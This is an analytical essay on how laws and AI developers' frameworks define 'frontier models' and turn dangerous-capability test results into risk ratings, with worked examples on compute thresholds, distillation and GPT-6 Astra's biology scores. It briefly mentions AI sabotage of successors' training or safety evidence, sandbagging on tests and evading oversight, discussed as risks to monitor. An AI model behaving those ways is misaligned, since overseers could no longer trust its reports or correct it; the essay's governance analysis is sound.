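Safety duties must begin early to affect how a company trains, tests and protects a model. A developer planning a training run knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it will use, so before buying the computing time it can calculate whether a compute threshold will cover the model. It cannot know how the model will rank against unreleased rival models, or which dangerous abilities testers will find.

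A count of training operations also leaves less room for argument than a benchmark ranking. Two people with the same training records should get nearly the same count, even if they disagree about what to include in borderline cases. A court or regulator can use the count without deciding which benchmarks matter.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares training compute with two other technical measures, the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset. All three are objective and tend to rise with capability. The paper reports that experts often consider compute the best of the three because it tracks performance most closely and is hard to manipulate. For example, a developer could stay under a parameter limit by training a smaller model on far more text, but the extra text would add compute, so the model would still exceed a compute limit.

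These advantages are strongest inside the company, because developers often don't publish their compute figures. Epoch falls back on estimating compute from benchmark scores, which a compute threshold was supposed to avoid relying on.

### Why compute can miss capable models

Training compute is an indirect measure of the risk that lawmakers care about. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but either relationship can weaken.

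Better training methods weaken the link between training compute and ability. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A developer could then match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations by using 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2027. The 2026 model would be far below the American threshold, and the 2027 model would be below the European one as well. The actual rate of improvement may differ, but any steady improvement would eventually bring equally capable models below both thresholds.

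Distillation can immediately produce a capable model that falls below a compute threshold. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model uses its outputs to train a model a tenth of the size on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 4.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 5% of the American threshold, and the small model may keep much of the large one's ability. At the chip speed and price used above, the training costs about $6.7 million, which is above the $5 million at which New York's original act would have covered the small model. The amended act counts the compute used to train a model and to modify it later. On the most natural reading, the large model's compute does not count toward the total for a newly trained small model. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a cheaper model from a capable one, including pruning, which removes parts that contribute little.

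None of the laws counts the compute that a model uses while answering. A model can improve its results by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs 8 × 10^11 operations per token. If a tester lets it make a thousand attempts at a hacking exercise, with 100,000 tokens each, this takes 8 × 10^19 operations. That is less than a millionth of the training total, but the extra attempts could let the model complete an exercise that it would otherwise fail.

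Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that this gap allows developers to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold. In his example, a capability might require 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it can use repeated sampling and longer reasoning. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. But GPT-6 Astra's puzzle-game scores did change greatly with different testing software and the same training compute.

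Ansari calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is right if "determines" means "fixes completely". But extra reasoning and better software can also help a model that took more compute to train, so these techniques do not make training compute irrelevant. Ansari still considers a threshold useful for finding models that deserve a closer look. The laws rely on it more heavily, because a model below the threshold gets no closer look.

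### A growing number of models

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as companies spend more on training. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures extrapolate from past trends. The true totals are likely to be higher, because Epoch's database concentrates on notable models, and a model only just over an old threshold is less likely to be notable or well documented.

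According to Epoch AI, only two models passed the lower threshold of 10^23 training operations in 2020, but developers released over 40 models above it in 2023. At that time, the training compute of the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. If that pace continues, a fixed threshold that starts equal to the largest model's training compute will be one sixteenth of the largest model's compute after two years and 1/256 after four.

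The Center for Data Innovation objects that a compute threshold meant to cover a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred, and that developers of harmless models will have to pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports. The revenue test in the state laws weakens this objection, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to write a framework or hire an auditor. The number of companies above the compute threshold may also be smaller than the number of models, since one company can develop several.

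Whether the growth is a fault depends on what the label is for. If "frontier" means the most advanced models of the day, then a 10^26 model will no longer qualify in 2030 and the line should rise. If it means models that could enable severe harm, raising the line is harder to justify, since a dangerous model stays dangerous after others overtake it. Better training methods are even a reason to lower the line, since developers will need fewer operations to reach the same dangerous ability, so the two most common criticisms of the 10^26 line support opposite changes.

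### Proposed remedies

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to drop the fixed compute threshold. It proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with companies to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. This definition would cover Heron if tests found it dangerous, and would exclude a large but harmless model. But unless the duty to test rested on another definition, a developer would have to test a model to learn whether testing was required. Someone would also have to choose the tests and decide how much elicitation was enough. The main definition in the 2023 executive order had this difficulty, which is why the order needed a numerical placeholder.

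A compute threshold can also be relative. Epoch AI's database counts a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. This definition doesn't need updating as models use more compute. But developers can't tell beforehand whether a model will qualify, because that depends on how much compute their rivals are secretly using. The definition would also exclude the sixth-ranked model, however dangerous it was.

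A regulator could instead change the number from time to time. The FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary of commerce review and adjust the thresholds at least every two years. The under secretary would aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. However, the bill allows only increases, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the power is to "increase" the thresholds. If algorithms improved so much that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations presented catastrophic risk, the under secretary could not lower the thresholds to include them.

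*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that an agency can usually clarify a definition in a statute but not override it. New York's financial regulator can make rules under the RAISE Act, but it probably cannot use them to change the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Recent court decisions have also made judges less willing to defer to federal agencies' interpretations of the law, so a definition that leaves more to an agency's discretion gives companies more to challenge.

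By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. It has to consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also align with any federal definition, as far as that fits the purposes of the law.

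The department can only advise, so the threshold will stay the same unless the legislature passes a new law. The department's instructions also favour a compute threshold over a capability test, because compute can be determined earlier and more simply. The statute also requires the department to keep the term "frontier model" applicable to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This standard depends on how models rank against each other, so following it would push the threshold up, even though the legislature warned in the same law's findings about dangerous models behind the frontier.

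Other reviews will follow. Starting in 2028, New York's regulator must include any recommended changes in an annual report. The version of the Illinois bill sent from one chamber to the other sets a January 1, 2029 date for a similar report. Epoch projects that well over 30 models will exceed 10^26 by then.

Ansari favours combining the two kinds of test, with training compute as a first screen and other controls afterwards. Europe's presumption comes closest to this. Under this approach, not every small model has to be tested, and the compute figure is not final. The difficulty is choosing the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 misses Heron, while 10^25 catches Heron along with dozens of other models and still misses the small distilled model unless the Commission notices it separately.

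## Which models developers decide to test

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities. Their examples were helping a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A definition based on danger would cover even a small distilled model if it could help someone make a weapon.

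Like the Center for Data Innovation's proposal, the definition is circular, because a developer has to test a model to learn whether it needs testing. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this, and some of them preferred to define the frontier as development that aims at new and broad capabilities, such as any training run that uses more compute than the models already in use. This alternative isn't circular, but it again relies on rank and compute.

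### Estimating danger before a test

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues looked for ways to make the estimate before a model exists, but they knew of no rigorous method. One option was a compute threshold, and they gave the example of 10^26 operations, the same figure President Biden's order used three months later. They suggested that a formula could lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

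Another option is to compare new models with one that testers have already cleared. If thorough tests show that model A lacks dangerous capabilities, a regulator can also clear every model it expects to perform worse than A. Only models that look better than the best cleared model then need attention, and that group shrinks as testers clear stronger models.

A developer's expectation that a new model won't outperform a known safe one can be wrong. For example, model B might take less compute to train than model A and score lower on general benchmarks, but still be better at hacking because its developer used a new algorithm or far more data about computer security. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that predicting whether a new model will outperform a known safe one is "far from straightforward". Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both now rely on such comparisons.

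Any definition would probably cover too many models, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted clear exemptions for those with no reasonable probability of being dangerous. They thought regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models could have dangerous capabilities.

### OpenAI's scope clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). The framework applies to a new release, or a change to an old one, if there is a "plausible chance" that it will reach one of these thresholds. It does not apply if an existing Safeguards Report, an internal document on a deployment's protections and how well they work, already addresses the risks associated with that threshold.

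"Plausible chance" serves the same purpose as "could" in the 2023 definition, but OpenAI doesn't say what probability counts as plausible. A company that considers a 1% chance plausible will test many more models than one that requires 20%.

OpenAI gives four examples of deployments the framework covers. The first is "every frontier model" it plans to release externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3. None of the framework's five main sections defines "frontier model". The examples of o1 and o3 suggest that OpenAI meant its strongest releases, but they leave unclear whether a smaller model such as o3-mini qualifies.

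The lack of a definition of "frontier model" would hardly matter if the general rule always determined which models need testing. The rule covers any model with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, whatever the model is called, so a company can't show that a model is out of scope just by denying that it is "frontier".

But the general rule has an exception for risks that an existing report addresses, and in those cases the "frontier model" label can matter. Suppose Heron's developer has adopted OpenAI's clause, rated Heron High for biology, and written a Safeguards Report on that risk. It then trains Heron 2, which might also reach High in biology but has no plausible chance of reaching any other threshold, and plans to offer it through the same product. The existing report already addresses the biology risk, so Heron 2 needs testing only if it counts as a frontier model. A lawyer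 might object that an example cannot widen the rule it illustrates, in which case Heron 2 wouldn't need testing even as a frontier model. Under either reading, the exception applies more often as a company's models cross more thresholds.

Another of OpenAI's examples is a significant change in how people can use an existing model. If OpenAI releases a model's weights or starts letting customers fine-tune it, the earlier reports may no longer apply, because outsiders can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The model is then in scope again, even though its weights haven't changed.

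### Distilled models and doubtful cases

OpenAI's preparedness evaluations cover incremental updates and distilled models only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". According to a footnote, if OpenAI has found that a model does not reach High capability, models derived from it by distillation, fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits) will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

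This method clears weaker models by comparing them with a tested one. It makes most sense for quantization, which normally makes a model cheaper to run and slightly worse. Fine-tuning is less predictable because its purpose is to improve the model at something. If a developer fine-tunes a model to find software bugs, the parent model's low cyber score is weak evidence about the new version. The word "unexpectedly" also brings back part of the circularity, since a developer that runs no tests on the new model may never notice an unexpected gain. Ordinary programming benchmarks could give a warning, but they might not show a gain in laboratory troubleshooting.

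The parent's result also becomes less reliable with age. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting methods keep appearing. A parent that fell just short of High one year might reach it with the next year's tools, and so might the models made from it.

The general rule applies to descendants of a model that reached High, which the footnote does not cover. A distilled model that keeps most of its parent's biological knowledge has a plausible chance of reaching High too, but the parent's Safeguards Report may already address the risk. If so, OpenAI can release the smaller model under the same protections without putting it through the tests.

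When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This gives the group more formal power than it has over safeguards, where it makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. But the group's members are OpenAI leaders, so the company still decides whether its own framework applies. OpenAI's transparency promises cover results for "major deployments", another undefined phrase, and do not require it to announce that a model fell outside the scope. An outsider who sees no test results for a new model cannot tell whether the group excluded it or nobody raised the question.

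### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do, with access to source code and training systems that no customer has. In an agentic system, a model takes many steps with the help of tools. OpenAI's framework covers agentic systems, including "significant agents deployed only internally", but only if they represent a substantial increase in the capability frontier. OpenAI sets no such condition for frontier models it releases externally. An internal agent that improves a little every week might never make a substantial jump, though after a year it would be far better than the version OpenAI last tested.

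OpenAI can also test a model during development if its forecasts suggest a risk of severe harm before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, praises the framework for giving prominence to the risk that a misaligned model causes harm during internal use. But it questions how much the framework commits OpenAI to, because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work.

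In August 2026 the framework did apply to a model before its release. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described new rules for monitoring its own research. Until then its monitoring had focused on frontier models in internal use and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had missed some other runs in which models used tools. The new rules require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools at all.

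These rules govern monitoring, not preparedness evaluations, but they show how a company can avoid using the word "frontier". Staff only have to decide whether a model is as capable as Sol, which they know well. OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. By November, it was describing separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

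### A second OpenAI definition

Since May 2026, OpenAI has defined "frontier model" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. The framework takes the term from California's law, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. It also covers models that pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's own approach, according to OpenAI (2026), and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

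A model can fall under one framework and not the other. A mediocre model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train falls under the legal framework, even if it has no plausible chance of reaching High. The distilled model from the previous section, with 4.8 × 10^24 operations, is below both the American and European thresholds. Unless the European Commission designates it, only the Preparedness Framework could require OpenAI to test it, and only if its capabilities were unexpectedly strong or the general rule applied.

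The two frameworks also use different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal framework includes risks that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model could therefore pose a risk that is covered by the legal framework but too small to count as severe under the Preparedness Framework.

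The legal framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter evaluations when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has changed. These are a sensible answer to the circularity problem because a quick test can show whether a full one is worthwhile, but OpenAI still decides whether to run them.

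### How Anthropic sets its scope

METR found that safety frameworks commonly include timelines for testing, with evaluations before deployment, during training or after release. Anthropic's early policy used a timetable instead of a label, requiring evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed testing would be worse. An outsider who knows the dates can check whether a developer followed a rule like this without deciding whether any particular model is "frontier".

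Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version requires Risk Reports that quantify risk across "all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). This includes deployed models that don't lead in any area. Because the reports assess the company's models together, a reader may learn less about a minor model from them than from a separate system card.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also has thresholds that depend on use as well as capability. One concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used heavily within major AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. The same model could meet this threshold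 at a company that lets it edit training code but not at one that uses it to summarise meetings.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it made that model a reference point by promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" its capabilities. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had determined that Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold that would have required one. Anthropic explained that ruling out the threshold had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Comparing a new model with Opus 4.5 is easier than ruling out the threshold, though Anthropic still judges what counts as "clearly" better.

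The table compares the scope of the three current documents.

| Document | What brings a model into scope | Who settles doubtful cases | Models in internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold, if no Safeguards Report addresses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Significant agents that substantially advance the capability frontier |
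| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The legal definitions in California and the EU | OpenAI at first, then the authorities | In some cases, for risks from evading oversight |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Deployment, for Risk Reports | Anthropic | Systems with heavy use and extensive access, for sabotage risk |

In each case the developer makes the first decision about whether to test its own model. Anthropic writes that the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough. Its proposal would apply the requirement to developers, and it suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so nobody would have to argue over the "frontier model" label at every release.

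### GPT-4.5, tested but "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on February 27, 2025. In the first version of the system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" because it introduced no new frontier capabilities compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models and scored below o1, o3-mini and the research agent deep research on most preparedness evaluations.

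OpenAI was using "frontier" to rank GPT-4.5 against its own models only. GPT-4.5 was trained with more compute than any other model the company had released. It would very probably also have qualified as a frontier model under the Frontier Model Forum's current one-year rule, since it improved on GPT-4o, which was less than a year old.

OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 regardless of the label, running automated preparedness evaluations throughout training and again on the launched version. In one set of hacking exercises, with 12 attempts at each, the model solved 53% of the high-school-level exercises, 16% of the college-level ones and 2% of the professional-level ones. METR had access to an earlier version for seven days and estimated that it could complete tasks that take a person about 30 minutes 50% of the time.

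OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4.5 medium risk overall. The *GPT-4.5 system card* lists medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. The biological tests found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but thought the ability might be an early sign of what later models could do. A company that skipped the tests because the model was "not frontier" would have missed that sign.

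OpenAI removed the sentence from the card within hours of the release, according to *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also noted the removal and found it peculiar that someone at OpenAI had felt the need to include the sentence. Deleting it did not declare GPT-4.5 a frontier model, but OpenAI dropped the classification that quickly and without new tests, so the classification did not follow from any fixed rule.

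### GPT-4.1, released without a system card

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family of models for developers, saying they outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. It published no system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

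The rewritten Preparedness Framework came out the day after the launch, so its scope clause was not yet in force. The spokesperson's statement was about publication, not testing. The missing card alone does not show that OpenAI skipped preparedness evaluations on GPT-4.1, because it may have run them and not published the results. But OpenAI had published the results that justified GPT-4.5's classification, whereas it used GPT-4.1's classification as the reason for not publishing a card.

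AI researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its transparency standards. The company replied that GPT-4.1, though better and faster than GPT-4o, did not need the same safety reporting as more capable models. It added that the model introduced no "new modalities or ways of interacting", according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

The best defence of OpenAI's decision is that it had already tested o1 and found it safe enough to release. If o1 was more capable than GPT-4.1, then GPT-4.1 was unlikely to give an attacker much that was new. Testers' time is limited, and OpenAI was releasing models more often than before, so a detailed report on a middling model would leave less time for the next one that might reach High. Anderljung and colleagues likewise wanted to exempt models with no reasonable probability of being dangerous.

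That argument depends on GPT-4.1 being weaker in the areas that matter, but a model can be weaker overall without being weaker in those areas. OpenAI advertised the model's gains in programming, the general skill closest to hacking. The point about new ways of interacting is even less convincing, because a model can take in the same text through the same interface as its predecessor and still be much better at finding security flaws. None of the three senses of "frontier" depends on the interface.

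A short report would also have taken little work. OpenAI had just run its automated tests on GPT-4.5, and the new framework put more weight on automated tests because releases were becoming more frequent. One page listing GPT-4.1's scores beside o1's would have let outside researchers check the comparison the defence relies on. The defence is therefore a much better argument for a shorter GPT-4.1 system card than for none.

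OpenAI then widened access in May 2025, adding GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for all users, including those on the free plan. If OpenAI released such a model today, California's law would require a transparency report if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the company considered it a frontier model. If training had taken less than that and the EU's rules didn't apply, OpenAI would again decide for itself whether to publish a report.

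## How test results become a capability rating

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, summarized a model's test results in a scorecard with four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Autonomy covered a model's ability to act, copy itself and improve itself without human help. Each category was rated low, medium, high or critical, and the model's overall rating was the highest of the four. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium overall, although it was low in two categories. OpenAI replaced this scheme seven weeks later.

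OpenAI scored each category twice, before and after safeguards. A model that could help someone make a weapon might score high before safeguards and medium after OpenAI had trained it to refuse. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing a model that still scored critical.

OpenAI got the second score by repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. A model trained to refuse does badly on a test about weapons, but its low score shows only that it refuses the questions as the testers worded them. Anyone who finds a wording that gets past the refusals can use the model's full ability. OpenAI called this scoring method "flawed" in the April 2025 rewrite and dropped it. The company now rates what a model can do without safeguards and assesses the safeguards separately.

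### What the 2025 rewrite changed

The rewritten framework has three tracked categories and only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved in the execution" of its preparedness work. A model rated low or medium could go on sale, so the difference between those two levels had little practical effect.

GPT-4.5's medium rating in biology did show the public that the model could already give experts some help. Under the current scheme, GPT-4.5 would get the same rating as a model that knew no biology, and readers would have to look at the test scores to see the difference.

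OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the capability to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure abilities closely tied to that harm. The harm must be severe, on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with tools from about 2021. And it must either take effect immediately or be impossible to remedy.

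OpenAI removed persuasion, the main category to be dropped, because it decided that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. An influence campaign usually works slowly, and others can expose and answer it, so it doesn't fit well with a criterion of immediate harm. But the effects of a campaign that swings an election may be very hard to reverse, and the definition of severe harm covers only casualties and financial damage. OpenAI still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations, but no model can get a high capability rating for persuasion because the category no longer has a threshold.

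OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new list of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds, because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also split up model autonomy, making self-improvement a tracked category and moving self-replication and acting alone over long periods to the research list. It added sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and undermining safeguards to the research list as well.

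The table paraphrases the thresholds for the three tracked categories.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
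| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

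A High capability makes an existing danger more likely or larger, while a Critical one creates a danger without precedent. OpenAI judges both against fixed baselines, from 2021 and 2024. If it instead compared each new model with the previous year's chatbots, every model might add only a little help, and none would reach High even as the total help grew. A fixed baseline also keeps a model's rating, unlike its rank, from falling when rivals catch up.

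OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has two indicators because one of them, AI progress at five times the 2024 speed, comes late. Three months at that speed would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, so a company that waited to measure the speed-up would already be far past the threshold. OpenAI therefore also counts a superhuman research agent, which it expects to see earlier.

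The High thresholds use terms that need interpretation, such as "meaningful" help and "reasonably" hardened targets. None of the thresholds is a number that a tester can measure directly, so OpenAI uses tests as proxies.

### The steps from a score to a finding

Every model in scope first goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that staff can repeat for each release. Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, so they use a version that rarely refuses and run it at its highest settings with the best available software around it. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers may also need to fine-tune the model, because attackers could do the same.

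For each automated test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI wants its tests to have high recall, meaning they rarely miss a dangerous model, and high precision, meaning their alarms are usually right. A lower indicative threshold catches more dangerous models but also causes more false alarms.

Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" if it needs more evidence. This might mean having experts try to get dangerous help from the model, paying an outside organisation to run longer tests, or setting up a wet-lab study. Volunteers in such a study could attempt harmless laboratory work with and without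 a model's help, so that researchers can measure the difference.

OpenAI says the finding is informed by the test results but also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework doesn't specify how many tests a model has to pass, or how much weight a wet-lab study should get relative to a benchmark. If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the group may end its assessment there, but it doesn't have to. A score above the threshold doesn't determine the finding either.

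Leaving room for judgement lets reviewers discount a result they know is misleading, for example because the test had faulty questions or the model had seen the answers in training. A rigid formula would turn that result into a wrong rating. But two groups of reviewers could both follow the framework, read the same Capabilities Report and still reach different ratings.

### A worked example

Suppose Heron's developer has adopted this procedure and uses a single hacking test with 100 tasks and an indicative threshold of 60. Heron passes 48 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from roughly 38 to 58. The whole interval is below the threshold, so the safety group finds that Heron is below High.

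A month later, an engineer gives Heron a better debugger and lets it keep notes between attempts, without changing its weights. Heron now passes 63 of the 100 tasks. The new interval runs from about 53% to 72%, so its true pass rate with these tools could still be below 60%, but its score is above the threshold the developer set in advance. The group orders a deep dive and then rates Heron High.

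The original interval was a valid estimate of how Heron would do on similar tasks with the same tools, but it did not cover how Heron would do with better tools. A larger test would not have helped. If Heron had passed 480 of 1,000 tasks, the interval would have narrowed to between 45 and 51 percent, and the developer would have been even more confident that Heron was below the threshold.

OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a task with one set of tools and a given number of attempts may pass it with better tools, but earlier passes still show that the model can do those tasks.

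The lower bound holds only if the passes are genuine. Suppose a reviewer discovers that solutions to ten of the 63 tasks Heron passed were on the internet before its training, and that Heron had memorised them. Without those passes, its score drops to 53, below the threshold again. The group now has to decide how much weight to give a test that has produced scores of 48, 63 and 53 for the same model.

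### Precautionary ratings

When OpenAI published the new framework in April 2025, it wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. It expected this to change soon. In June its executives told Axios that upcoming models would probably reach the high-risk classification for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported.

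In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision a precaution. In February 2026, it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex.

In practice, OpenAI now bases its ratings on one of three findings: the model is at a threshold, it is below the threshold, or the company cannot rule the capability out. The framework does not list the third as a possible outcome.

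A developer needs positive evidence that a model has the capability a threshold describes before finding that the model has reached it. For a High rating in biology, that could be a study in which novices did much better at relevant laboratory work with the model than with the tools available in 2021. Such evidence is easier to get in cybersecurity, where testers can watch a model break into a copy of a real system. OpenAI relied partly on such demonstrations when it gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cybersecurity in September 2026.

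To conclude that a model is below a threshold, testers need evidence that it lacks a necessary capability. Every score is a lower bound on what the model can do, so low scores support this conclusion only if the testers tried seriously to elicit its full ability. The further the scores fall short, the stronger the evidence. Testers can also look for a bottleneck, a skill that every route to the harm requires. If the model clearly lacks that skill, high scores on other tests matter less.

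"Not ruled out" means that the tests have not shown the capability to be absent, so reasonable doubt is enough to justify the phrase. OpenAI used almost these words about Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026. By the time it released the model on September 3, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Precaution makes sense when the studies are slow and one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If OpenAI waited for a wet-lab study before adding safeguards to a model that turned out to be dangerous, attackers could use the model in the meantime. If it added safeguards to a model that turned out to be harmless, some biologists would get unnecessary refusals and the company would spend money on monitoring.

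But precautionary ratings are less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Sol, the new flagship, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The shared rating does not show whether Luna could do nearly as much as Sol or whether OpenAI could not rule out High capability in either. A series of High ratings also does not show whether the models are getting more dangerous.

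### GPT-6 Astra's results in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports eight current biology tests. The four for the High threshold cover laboratory troubleshooting and practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down. The four for the Critical threshold cover biological prediction, as a stand-in for the ability to design something new.

| Threshold | Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as right | Indicative threshold | Crossed |
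|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% | Yes |
| High | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% | No |
| High | Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% | Only with refusals counted |
| High | TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% | Yes |
| Critical | AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | 0.528 | – | 0.600 | No |
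| Critical | SHP2 Protein Function Prediction | 0.40 | – | 0.60 | No |
| Critical | Coronavirus–ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen | 0.45 | – | 0.75 | No |
| Critical | Phage–plasmid Co-evolution (lower is better) | 12.58 | – | 9.40 | No |

OpenAI counts Astra as having crossed the threshold on three of the four High tests. One of those results depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The Tacit Knowledge test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers and another 16 questions where it refused or gave only a partial answer for safety reasons. OpenAI counts all 16 as right, to avoid mistaking a safety response for a lack of knowledge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, leaves refused questions out. By that method Astra would have 38 right out of 44, or 86%, still above the 80% threshold.

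Refusals also make it harder to compare models. Astra refused more often on some of these tests than its predecessors did, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training instead of greater ability. In SecureBio's own results, Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on the Virology Capabilities Test, 57.8%, but it scored 61.6% on World-Class Biology, six points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

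Most of the indicative thresholds for High are based on human experts' scores. On the virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at its estimate of the experts' 80th percentile. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so about three people's scores largely determine its threshold. The exact threshold matters less for Astra, which cleared it by 12 points even before any adjustment.

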